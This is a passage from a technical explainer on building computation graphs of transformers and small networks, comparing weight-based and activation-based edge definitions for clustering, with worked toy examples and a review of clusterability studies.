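# Weight-based and interaction-based edges in transformer computation graphs

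## Transformers as graphs, and how graphs are cut into clusters

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Researchers who study its internals often represent it as a graph. The nodes, here called units, are the network's small components, and each edge has a number for how strongly one unit influences another. An algorithm can then cut the graph into clusters, which are groups of units with strong edges among themselves and weak edges to everything else.

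Researchers hope that a cluster carries a capability, meaning something measurable that the model can do, such as copying a repeated sequence or adding two numbers. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, wanted such modules so that an engineer could understand a network by inspecting them one at a time and combining the findings. If hazardous knowledge had its own cluster, a developer could also delete that cluster and leave the rest of the model alone. "Unlearning" methods instead train a model to forget such knowledge, but Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the ones they tested appear to hide it. Whether any such cluster turns up depends on what the edges measure, which researchers must choose because a transformer has no predefined edges.

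### What a transformer computes

The first step is a lookup. An embedding table turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers; in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that many of these studies use, $d$ is 768. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Nothing overwrites the stream, so its value is always a plain sum. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes it for position $i$ as

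$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i),$$

where $t_i$ is the token, $\mathrm{pos}(i)$ is a vector for the position (some models handle position inside attention instead), and $\Delta_c(i)$ is whatever the earlier component $c$ added.

Each layer contributes an attention block and then an MLP block. The attention block consists of heads, and a head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. Its query-key part settles where to take information from: it compares a query vector computed at the current position with a key vector computed at each position up to and including the current one, and turns the matches into attention weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. The value-output part settles what to take and where to put it:

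$$\mathrm{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

$W_V$ extracts information from the stream at position $j$, and $W_O$ adds the result to the stream at position $i$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that one can study the two parts separately.

The MLP block works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. Neuron $u$ has a reading vector $w^{\mathrm{in}}_u$ and a writing vector $w^{\mathrm{out}}_u$. It takes the dot product of the stream with the first, passes the result through a nonlinear function $g$, and adds that multiple of the second back to the stream:

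$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g\big(w^{\mathrm{in}}_u \cdot x\big)\, w^{\mathrm{out}}_u .$$

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the reading vector as a pattern detector. In many recent models a neuron has a second reading vector that acts as a gate, but it still writes along one fixed direction. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score per vocabulary token, and a final function turns the scores into probabilities.

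### The weight between two units

In a plain layered network, the weight from a neuron to a neuron in the next layer is an entry in a matrix, and one can simply look it up. A transformer has no such entry for a neuron in layer 3 and a neuron in layer 9. The first adds to the stream, the second reads from it, and no parameter belongs to the pair. But the stream is linear, so one can multiply the two steps together:

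$$V_{ji} = w^{\mathrm{in}}_j \cdot w^{\mathrm{out}}_i .$$

The virtual weight is the dot product of the vector the source writes along and the vector the target reads along. Suppose the residual stream had three dimensions, the source wrote along $(2, 0, 1)$ and the target read along $(1, 5, -1)$. The virtual weight would be $2 + 0 - 1 = 1$, so each unit of activation in the source would raise the target's input by one. The target's 5 has no effect because the source writes nothing in that dimension.

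Rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, changes the raw entries of $w^{\mathrm{in}}$ and $w^{\mathrm{out}}$ but not the model's behaviour or its virtual weights. This is a good reason to prefer virtual weights to the raw entries. However, a virtual weight covers only the direct route between two units, not the routes through layers in between. It also ignores layer normalization, which rescales the stream before each block by a factor that varies with the input. And a head reads the stream separately for queries, keys and values, so a pair of heads has three virtual connections, each a matrix that must be reduced to a number.

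The resulting graph is very large, and almost none of its edge weights are exactly zero. Wang counts about 630 million candidate pairs in GPT-2 small, all of which interact through the same 768 dimensions.

### Features and superposition

Many studies use features as the units instead of neurons or heads. Features are directions or learned units meant to stand for one concept each. Studies use them because of superposition, the packing of more features into a space than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference, because one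 active feature also looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Larger spaces can hold many more features with little interference, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

Connections are crowded in the same way, because features write to and read from the same narrow residual stream. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* explains that two features that never interact on real text can therefore have a large virtual weight between them. Such an interference weight is irrelevant or even harmful to the model's behaviour, but it persists because the stream is too narrow for all such weights to be zero. This is probably the most serious worry for anyone who hopes to read a model's organisation from its weights.

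To find features, researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activity in terms of a few active features at a time, or a transcoder, which imitates the MLP layers using features. Recent work makes it less clear that this second network is necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model on each pass, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* goes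 furthest, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for mixed neurons, though the essay calls itself a working hypothesis. Better units would still not settle what an edge is, because neurons and features both interact through the residual stream.

### Two families of edges

A weight edge comes from the parameters alone. In a plain network it is the absolute value of the weight,

$$A_{ij} = |W_{ij}|,$$

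which is what Filan and colleagues used; in a transformer $|V_{ji}|$ takes its place. It needs no data, and one computation serves for every input the model will ever see. Its weak point is scale: one can often enlarge a unit's incoming weights and shrink its outgoing ones without changing what the network computes, and the edges change anyway.

An interaction edge comes from running the model. The basic form multiplies the source's activation by the gradient of the target, the rate at which the target $z_j$ changes as the source changes:

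$$I_{ij}(x) = a_i(x)\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial a_i}(x).$$

This estimates how much the target's value on input $x$ would drop if the source were set to zero. Ferrando and colleagues present the same product as a way to attribute a prediction to the words of the prompt, and the calculation is the same for two internal units.

The two definitions are closely related. If the target is a neuron's input and only the direct path counts, the gradient equals the virtual weight (ignoring layer normalization), so $I_{ij} = a_i V_{ji}$. An interaction edge is then a weight edge multiplied by the source's activation. A source that is inactive whenever the target matters can have a very large weight edge and an interaction edge of zero.

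The gradient is near zero where a nonlinear function is flat, even if removing the source entirely would change the target a lot. Methods such as integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging over a range of values. The target can also be the model's final output instead of another unit. *Edge attribution patching*, from *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), scores every edge by its estimated effect on one task and keeps the top few. Measuring those effects directly would take a separate run of the model for each edge, but *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that the gradient estimate needs only a small constant number of runs.

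Interaction edges vary from one input to the next, so building a single graph means averaging them over many inputs, usually after dropping their signs. Standard clustering methods also require non-negative, undirected edges, so the graph being clustered generally no longer shows whether one unit excites or suppresses another.

### Scoring and finding a partition

Two scores dominate this literature. Modularity compares the edge weight inside clusters with what one would expect by chance. Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, define it for weighted graphs. Added up cluster by cluster, it is

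$$Q = \sum_{C}\,\sum_{i,j \in C} \frac{1}{2m}\Big(A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\Big),$$

where the first sum runs over the clusters $C$ and the second over all pairs of units inside one, $k_i$ is the total edge weight at unit $i$, and $m$ is the total in the graph. High is good. The term $k_i k_j / 2m$ is the weight the pair would have if each unit kept its total but spread it at random.

For the normalized cut, or n-cut, low is good:

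$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k) = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_l, \bar X_l)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_l)} .$$

The numerator is the edge weight leaving cluster $X_l$, and the denominator is the summed edge weight of its members. Without the denominator, the best cut often separates a single unit from the rest, as von Luxburg (2007) explains in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*. The tutorial also describes the n-cut in terms of a random walk that is more likely to follow heavier edges. For two clusters, the n-cut is the probability that a walk inside the first cluster leaves it in one step, plus the same probability for the second.

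A graph of six units illustrates both scores. The units form two triangles joined by one edge, and every edge has strength 1. Cutting that bridge gives $Q = 0.36$ and an n-cut of $1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29$. Splitting off a single unit away from the bridge is much worse, with $Q = -0.04$ and an n-cut of 1.17. If only the bridge changes, to strength 10, $Q$ for the two triangles drops to $-0.125$. A partition that puts the two bridge units in one cluster and each triangle's remaining pair in its own cluster then has $Q = 0.16$, so measuring one edge differently can change which partition scores higher.

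Finding the best partition exactly is infeasible for large graphs, so researchers use heuristics. The Louvain method of Blondel and colleagues starts with every unit in its own cluster. It moves units one at a time into whichever neighbouring cluster raises $Q$ most, until no move helps, then treats each cluster as a single unit and repeats the process. The result depends on the order in which it visits the units. Maximizing modularity also tends to merge small groups. On a ring of 30 tight five-unit groups, Louvain's first pass finds all 30, but the second merges them in pairs because that raises $Q$. Users can adjust a resolution parameter, which scales the chance term, to favour more or fewer clusters.

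A worse defect of Louvain is that it can leave a cluster in disconnected pieces when the unit holding it together moves to another cluster. In *From Louvain to Leiden*, Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018) found that up to 25% of clusters in their experiments were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. Their Leiden method adds a refinement step that can split a cluster before the merging step, and they prove that the clusters it produces are connected.

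Spectral clustering tries to minimize the n-cut. The exact problem is hard because each unit must either belong to a cluster or not. If membership can instead take any real value, the problem can be solved by computing eigenvectors of a matrix built from the edges. These eigenvectors give each unit a set of coordinates, and a standard clustering method then groups units whose coordinates are close together. The user must choose the number of clusters beforehand, and the resulting n-cut is not guaranteed to be close to the lowest possible.

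All of these methods return clusters whether or not the clusters are meaningful. Blondel and colleagues clustered 2.6 million Belgian phone customers by how often they called one another, and could check the result unusually well because they knew each customer's language. In all but one of the 36 clusters with more than 10,000 people, over 85% spoke the same language. Transformer units have no such labels. von Luxburg also knew of no theory on how the choice of graph affects the clusters, so researchers have to compare edge definitions by experiment.

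### Testing a cluster by ablation

The experiment is to ablate the cluster, by removing its units or fixing them at a constant, and see what the model can no longer do. Wang's protocol for attention heads is a good one to follow. It fixes what each head in the cluster gathers from the text at its average over a body of text, so the head still adds a typical value to the residual stream but no longer responds to the input.

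To test the copying capability, Wang feeds the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat of them, and measures how much the prediction error drops from the first block to the second. Random tokens are unpredictable, so any drop must come from copying. The ablation's effect is the share of that drop it eliminates. Wang also tracks the error on ordinary text, because a model that can no longer predict English will also fail at copying, and that would not count as removing a specific capability.

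The controls are five random sets of heads, each with as many heads in every layer as the cluster has. Size has to match because removing more heads generally does more damage, and depth has to match because some layers matter more than others. When a cluster contains more than half of a layer's heads, any control set matched by layer must include some of the cluster's own heads. This happens in the larger models, for which Wang also reports controls matched only on total size.

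## Two small networks in which the definitions disagree

Weight edges and interaction edges can give opposite clusters even in networks small enough to work out by hand, such as the two invented examples in this section. In one, rescaling a neuron's weights moves it to a different cluster without changing the function the network computes. The other has large weights that have no effect when the network runs on the data.

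### Rescaling a neuron

Unit $a$ feeds neuron $h$ with weight 2, and $h$ feeds unit $b$ with weight 1. The neuron applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a), \qquad b = h .$$

The weight edges are 2 and 1. When an algorithm splits the three units into two clusters, putting $h$ with $a$ gives an n-cut of 1.2 and putting it with $b$ gives 1.5. A lower n-cut is better, so the algorithm puts $h$ with $a$.

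Now multiply the incoming weight by 1/4 and the outgoing weight by 4:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5a), \qquad b = 4h .$$

The neuron's value is a quarter of what it was and the next weight is four times as large, so $b$ is the same as before for every value of $a$. But the weight edges are now 0.5 and 4. Putting $h$ with $a$ gives an n-cut of 1.8 and putting it with $b$ gives 1.06, so $h$ moves to $b$'s cluster.

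This is a rescaling symmetry, a change of the weights that leaves the network's function the same. It exists because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda z) = \lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $\lambda$. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) gives the general rule, which multiplies all of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and its bias by $\lambda$ and divides all its outgoing weights by $\lambda$. Each hidden neuron can have a different $\lambda$. In the example, only the product of the two weights is fixed, at 2. With $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{2}$, both edges would be 1.41, and $h$ would be connected equally strongly to both sides. The size of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights relative to its outgoing ones therefore reveals nothing about what the network computes.

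Rescaling $h$ changes some interaction edges but not others. Let $a = 1$. The attribution from $a$ to $h$ is the source's activation times the gradient, which is $1 \times 2 = 2$ in the original network and $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ in the rescaled one. It falls because it measures a change in $h$, which is now on a smaller scale. The attribution from $h$ to $b$ is $2 \times 1 = 2$ in the original network and $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ in the rescaled one. It is unchanged because the smaller activation cancels the larger gradient. The two edges had equal scores before rescaling, but the edge into $h$ now has a quarter of the score of the edge out of it.

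There are two ways to repair this. One is to normalise, for example by dividing each attribution by the target's own value. The edge from $a$ to $h$ then scores $2/2 = 1$ in the original network and $0.5/0.5 = 1$ in the rescaled one. The other is to measure the edge's effect on the output, which here is $b$. Removing the connection from $a$ to $h$ lowers $b$ from 2 to 0 in both networks. The gradient estimate of this effect is also 2 in both, since $1 \times 2 \times 1 = 1 \times 0.5 \times 4 = 2$. If $b$ were another hidden neuron, its scale would be arbitrary too, and the effect would have to be measured on the model's actual output. Gradient edges are independent of scale only if they are normalised or measured by their effect on the output.

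Rescaling a trained model can change decisions based on its gradients even when its predictions stay the same. Kim (2026) tested this in *Same Function, Different Gradients*. One such decision is which attention heads to remove, ranked by the size of their weights' gradients. In the worst case, a sentiment classifier, the rankings before and after rescaling disagreed on four of the 22 heads to remove. One pruned model classified 94.84% of validation examples correctly and the other 50.92%, which is about chance. Kim also proves that, under mild conditions, for any ranking, some choice of scales produces it. These results concern raw weight gradients, not attributions between units, and Kim notes that multiplying a gradient by the matching activation or weight cancels this kind of rescaling, as happens on the edge from $h$ to $b$.

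### The same freedom in a transformer

Inside an attention head the freedom is much larger than one scale per neuron. A head's output depends on its value and output matrices only through the product $W_O W_V$, so any invertible matrix $M$ can go in between:

$$(W_O M^{-1})(M W_V) = W_O W_V .$$

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, describe this alongside the corresponding symmetry of the query and key matrices. $M$ can mix dimensions as well as stretch them, which means it can create edges where there were none. Take a head with two internal dimensions that copies input 1 to output 1 through the first and input 2 to output 2 through the second. Both matrices are the identity, and the graph consists of two separate chains. Now choose

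$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first internal dimension now reads both inputs, and the second writes to both outputs, cancelling the unwanted term that the first adds to output 1. The head still copies each input to its own output, but its graph is connected. In GPT-2 small, $M$ is a 64-by-64 matrix, which gives each head 4,096 free numbers. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) identifies further parameter freedom.

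A head's internal dimensions are therefore poor units for a weight graph. The whole head is safer, provided the edges come from products such as $W_O W_V$ and not from either matrix alone. Layer normalization introduces a similar problem because it multiplies each dimension of the stream by a learned gain before the next block reads it. Scale can move between that gain and the following weights without changing the output, which Shirodkar (2026) lists as another exact symmetry in *Dead-Direction Conditioners*. Multiplying the gain into the reading weights before computing edges removes this symmetry.

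Whether an MLP neuron can be rescaled without changing the network's output depends on its nonlinear function. Zhao and colleagues list ReLU and its variant LeakyReLU among the functions that allow any positive rescaling, whereas tanh allows only a flip of sign. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that does not allow any positive rescaling. If $h$ in the example used GELU, then with $a = 1$ the original network would give $b = 1.95$ and the rescaled one $b = 1.38$. The curve bends near zero, so shrinking a neuron's input moves it to a part of the curve with a different shape. GELU therefore ties the neuron to a particular scale, but a large weight is still not necessarily important.

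Many newer models again allow some weights to be rescaled without changing the output. A gated neuron has two reading vectors, and only the gate's passes through the nonlinear function. The other enters by plain multiplication, so one can scale it by $c$ and the writing vector by $1/c$ with no effect on the output, as Kim points out for Llama-style models. The gate's reading vector stays fixed because its function (usually SiLU) is not compatible with rescaling, as *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (2026) also notes. This rescaling changes virtual weights too. Doubling the plain reading vector doubles every virtual weight computed from it, and halving the writing vector halves every virtual weight out of the neuron. Heads also keep some freedom in models with rotary position embedding, which encodes position by rotating queries and keys. The rotation restricts which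 matrices a query-key pair can absorb, but it still allows a single scale per head.

In eight public models, Kim found that balancing the paired projections took scales between 0.837 and 1.077, much closer to 1 than the factor of 4 in the example. This is reassuring about whole projections, though individual neurons may vary more. Some software also rescales weights on purpose. Certain methods for compressing a model to lower numerical precision first even out the ranges of adjacent layers' weights, so a researcher could compute different weight edges from two copies of a model that compute the same function until the precision is reduced.

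### Connections that do nothing on the data

Even if every weight had a natural scale, a large weight might never matter. Consider two sources and two targets:

$$t_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s_1 - 3s_2), \qquad t_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s_2 - 3s_1).$$

On each input, one source is 1 and the other is 0, and each source is 1 on half of the inputs. The network copies each source to the target with the same number, so $t_1 = s_1$ and $t_2 = s_2$. We call the edges $s_1$–$t_1$ and $s_2$–$t_2$ matched, and the edges $s_1$–$t_2$ and $s_2$–$t_1$ crossed.

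By absolute weight, each matched edge has strength 1 and each crossed edge has strength 3. The clusters $\{s_1, t_2\}$ and $\{s_2, t_1\}$ have modularity $Q = 0.25$, while the clusters that fit the task, $\{s_1, t_1\}$ and $\{s_2, t_2\}$, have $Q = -0.25$. A clustering algorithm would therefore group each source with the target it never activates.

Attributions give the opposite answer. When $s_1$ is active, its attribution to $t_1$ is $1 \times 1 = 1$. Its attribution to $t_2$ is 0, because the input to $t_2$ is $-3$, where ReLU is flat. The inactive source $s_2$ contributes nothing to either target. Averaged over both kinds of input, the matched edges have strength 0.5 and the crossed edges have strength 0, which gives the task's clusters $Q = 0.5$.

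Ablation supports the attributions, since deleting both crossed weights changes no output on this data. Setting them to $-100$ would also change no output, but it would make the wrong clusters look even better by weight. Zhao and colleagues use the term data-dependent symmetry for parameter changes that preserve a network's outputs only on particular data. The crossed weights resemble interference weights, though this network was built to include them.

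The attributions produce the correct clusters only because the target is the neuron's value after ReLU. If it were the input before ReLU, the attribution from $s_1$ to $t_2$ would be $1 \times (-3) = -3$. The averages would then be 0.5 for matched edges and 1.5 for crossed ones, in the same ratio as the weights, and the wrong clusters would again score highest, with $Q = 0.25$. A method that scores inputs before the nonlinearity can avoid this by drawing edges only into active targets.

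### When both sources are active

When both sources equal 1, each target in the same network receives $1 - 3 = -2$, so both output 0. Without the crossed weights both would output 1, so the crossed weights fully explain the network's output on this input. Yet ReLU is flat at $-2$, so every gradient is zero, and so are all four attributions. Zero was the correct attribution for the crossed edges on the previous input, where their weights were irrelevant, but here it misses their effect.

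*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives a one-variable case: $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, but its gradient at 2 is zero. Inhibitory connections are especially prone to this problem, because a connection that successfully suppresses its target pushes it into the ReLU's flat region, where the connection's own gradient is zero.

Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input, do not always help. If both sources rise together from 0 to 1, the input to each target is negative throughout, so the average gradient is still zero. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, work through a similar case with a single ReLU. The average depends heavily on the path. If $s_1$ stays at 1 and only $s_2$ rises, $t_1$ falls from 1 to 0 over the first third of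 the path with a gradient of $-3$, and the average is $-1$, which equals the effect of the inhibition.

Smooth activation functions have a small gradient where ReLU has a zero one, and Pramanik and colleagues expect this to cause much the same trouble. The gradient can even have the wrong sign. With GELU instead of ReLU, the slope at $-2$ is slightly negative, and the attribution from $s_2$ to $t_1$ is $+0.26$. This suggests that $s_2$ excites $t_1$, but setting $s_2$ to zero would raise $t_1$ by 0.89.

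Another approach compares whole changes instead of slopes. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) propose a rule called RevealCancel, which treats a neuron's positive and negative inputs separately. For each, it averages the effect of adding that input alone and the effect of adding it when the other is already present. For $t_1$ with both sources active, the positive input raises the target by 1 alone and by 0 when the negative input is present, so its average is 0.5. The negative input has no effect alone and lowers the target by 1 when the positive input is present, so its average is $-0.5$. The inhibition again gets a nonzero score, equal in size to that of the excitation it cancelled.

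The table shows the edge strengths under each definition, averaged over inputs and without signs. "Removing the edge" means deleting one connection and recording how much its target changes.

| Edge definition | One source active: matched | One source active: crossed | Both active: matched | Both active: crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute weight | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Activation times gradient | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
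| Removing the edge | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| RevealCancel | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

How often this happens outside toy examples depends on the task. Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients did about as well as activation times gradient on images of handwritten digits, which they took as a sign that flat regions rarely caused errors on that task. On simulated DNA, where one label required two different sequence patterns to appear together, both methods occasionally missed one of the patterns. Using the RevealCancel rule in the network's fully connected layer corrected this, but the rule can also give credit to inputs that are only noise below a neuron's threshold. Both tests concern inputs to small classifiers, so they are weak evidence about edges inside a transformer.

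The clusters found by removing edges change with the data, even though this looks like the most trustworthy definition in the table. Suppose both sources are active on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and the rest are split evenly between $s_1$ alone and $s_2$ alone. The matched edges then have an average strength of $(1-p)/2$ and the crossed edges $p$. The matched clusters score higher below $p = 1/3$ and the crossed clusters score higher above it, although the weights are the same. Both answers are defensible, because the network copies its sources on some inputs and suppresses its targets on others, and the mix of inputs determines which behaviour contributes more to the average. Activation times gradient, by contrast, favours the matched clusters for every $p$ below 1, and at $p = 1$ it gives a graph with no edges.

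## Absolute weights as edges: the clusterability studies of 2020 and 2021

The weight-edge approach began with image classifiers. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) clustered small networks by the absolute size of their weights, and Filan and colleagues extended the work to larger networks in 2021. Researchers had grouped neurons into modules before, but these studies added a baseline by checking whether a trained network splits into clusters more easily than a network with the same weights randomly shuffled.

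### The procedure

The 2020 study uses multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Each MLP has four hidden layers of 256 neurons and sorts small images into ten classes. The graph's nodes are the input pixels, the hidden neurons and the ten outputs. Two nodes in adjacent layers are joined by an edge whose weight is the absolute value of the network weight between them. The graph leaves out biases and any neuron with no remaining connections.

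Spectral clustering then divides the nodes into four clusters in the 2020 study and 12 in the 2021 study. The network's score is the n-cut of this division. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's connection weight that connects to nodes outside the cluster.

The n-cut depends on the architecture as well as on training. An algorithm can cut a deep network between its layers, so depth alone lowers the n-cut. Filan's 2024 thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, which restates and extends this work, gives n-cuts of 10.90 to 10.95 for small untrained convolutional networks, close to the 11 that a random division into 12 equal clusters would produce. Much deeper untrained networks have n-cuts between 8.45 and 8.63.

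To allow for this, the researchers shuffle the entries of each weight matrix in the trained network, cluster the shuffled network and compute its n-cut. The 2020 study does this 320 times per network and the 2021 study 50 times. If a network's n-cut is lower than those of all 50 shuffled versions, its p-value is about 0.02.

A shuffled copy has the same layers as the trained network, and each layer has the same weights, including zeros, in different positions. If the trained network scores lower, the arrangement of its weights must be responsible. But some neurons in a trained network have much more total weight than others, and shuffling spreads that weight more evenly across the layer. A network can therefore differ from its shuffles because of how weight is distributed among individual neurons, even if those neurons do not form groups with separate functions.

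### How clusterable the networks were

The 2020 study trained ten networks in each of six conditions, using three datasets, each with and without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs, here in greyscale). After ordinary training, the researchers pruned each network, gradually removing its smallest weights until 90% were zero.

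| Dataset | Dropout | Networks below all 320 shuffles | Mean n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.73 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

These differences are statistically clear but small. With four clusters, an n-cut of 2.00 means half of a typical cluster's connection weight leaves it. In the most clusterable condition, Fashion-MNIST with dropout, 43% leaves, compared with 50% in the shuffles. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* calls the trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". An engineer studying one cluster at a time would have to ignore almost half of its connection weight.

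Dropout had a large effect, lowering the n-cut on every dataset. One might expect the opposite, because dropout discourages a neuron from relying on a few inputs, which should spread connections out. Pruning also made networks more clusterable. Of the ten MNIST networks trained without dropout, only one had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles before pruning, compared with seven afterwards.

Some of this comes from which connections survive pruning rather than their sizes. The researchers also ran a shuffle that moves only the non-zero weights, which preserves the pattern of connections. On Fashion-MNIST without dropout, all ten networks scored below every ordinary shuffle, but none scored below every shuffle that preserved the pattern.

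The results also depended on the number of clusters. They were much the same with four, seven or ten clusters, but with two, no MNIST or Fashion-MNIST network was more clusterable than all its shuffled versions, while nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were, with or without dropout.

The researchers also trained networks on images of pure noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels, and after pruning they were no more clusterable than their shuffles. With 3,000 images and no dropout, the networks memorised every label, and all ten had a lower n-cut than any of their shuffles. Their average n-cut was 1.88, the same as for Fashion-MNIST without dropout. So clusterability accompanies learning rather than following automatically from the training algorithm. But random labels have no subtasks for a cluster to perform, so a low n-cut is poor evidence that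 the clusters implement capabilities.

The researchers initially suspected that clusters form because different regions of a network process different kinds of input. To test this, they trained networks on mixtures of datasets. Networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 together had a lower average n-cut (1.82) than networks trained on either alone. Mixing MNIST with simple images of vertical lines gave 1.76, between 1.60 for lines alone and 2.00 for MNIST alone. They drew no conclusion from these results.

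The later work covers convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. A node is a channel, meaning one filter's output over the whole image, and an edge is the sum of the absolute values of the weights connecting two channels. Pruning did not make small convolutional networks more clusterable than their shuffles. VGG networks, a deeper convolutional design, were usually more clusterable than their shuffles on CIFAR-10 only after both dropout and pruning. Filan also tested six public networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and all six were more clusterable than their shuffles.

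### Whether the scores depend on scale

The 2020 study notes that multiplying every weight in a network by the same number leaves the n-cut unchanged. Rescaling individual neurons, however, changes the n-cut. It can move a neuron to another cluster, as the previous section showed, and it can also make a network look clusterable when it did not before.

In a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and two outputs, where every weight is 1, the best split into two clusters has an n-cut of 1. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 4 and dividing its outgoing weights by 4, then doing the reverse to the second neuron, doesn't change the function the network computes. But the first neuron now clusters with the inputs and the second with the outputs, and the n-cut falls to 0.12. If each layer had 256 neurons and half of the hidden ones were rescaled each way, the n-cut would still be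 0.12, while shuffled copies would score above 0.9, so the network would easily pass the shuffle test. It could not have passed before rescaling, because all its weights were equal and every shuffle was identical to it.

Filan recognises this problem in an experiment that penalises poor clusterability during training, because a network could reduce the penalty just by rescaling its neurons. After each training step, the method therefore resets the norm of every hidden neuron's incoming weights (with its bias) to $\sqrt{2}$ and adjusts the outgoing weights to compensate. The 2020 procedure for measuring ordinary networks uses the weights without this normalisation. There is no particular reason for ordinary training to produce the pattern in the example, so rescaling probably does not explain all of the results, but the shuffle test cannot rule it out.

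Resetting the norms would give every rescaled copy of a network the same graph. The clusters would still depend on scale, because choosing a larger or smaller norm would move the neuron in the previous section's example from one cluster to the other.

Normalisation layers need separate treatment. Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which divides each channel by its typical spread $\sigma$ and multiplies it by a learned factor $\gamma$. In *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Casper and colleagues (2021) multiply the weights before such a layer by $\gamma/(\sigma + \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. This removes one source of arbitrary scale, because doubling a channel's raw incoming weights also doubles $\sigma$ and leaves the edges practically the same. But if a ReLU follows, the rescaling symmetry remains, because one can still double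 both $\gamma$ and the layer's learned shift, then halve the next layer's weights.

### The first lesion test

Because a low n-cut does not show that a cluster does anything in particular, the 2020 study included a small lesion test ("lesion" is an older name for ablation). The researchers divided one network trained on Fashion-MNIST into ten clusters and split each cluster by layer, which gave 24 groups of neurons. They disabled one group at a time by setting its incoming weights to zero. They called a group important if it made up at least 5% of its layer, if disabling it reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point, and if disabling it reduced accuracy more than disabling any of 100 random sets of neurons of the same size in the same layer.

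Nine of the 24 groups were important. The most striking one contained about a quarter of the first hidden layer. Disabling it lowered accuracy by 18.7 percentage points, while disabling random sets of the same size lowered it by 0.4 on average. Of the other 15 groups, six were too small to count, five lowered accuracy by a statistically significant amount but less than one point when disabled, and four failed the significance test.

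They also disabled important groups in pairs. When removing one group did no significant extra damage once another was gone, they inferred that information flows between the two. The parts of one cluster in layers 2, 3 and 4 showed this dependence, as hoped, but so did several pairs from different clusters.

The random sets match each group in layer and size but not in total weight. Clustering by weight could gather the most strongly connected neurons in a layer, and removing those might do unusual damage even if they had no common function. A control matched on total weight would distinguish between strong connections and a common function as the cause of the damage.

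### Weights against activation correlations

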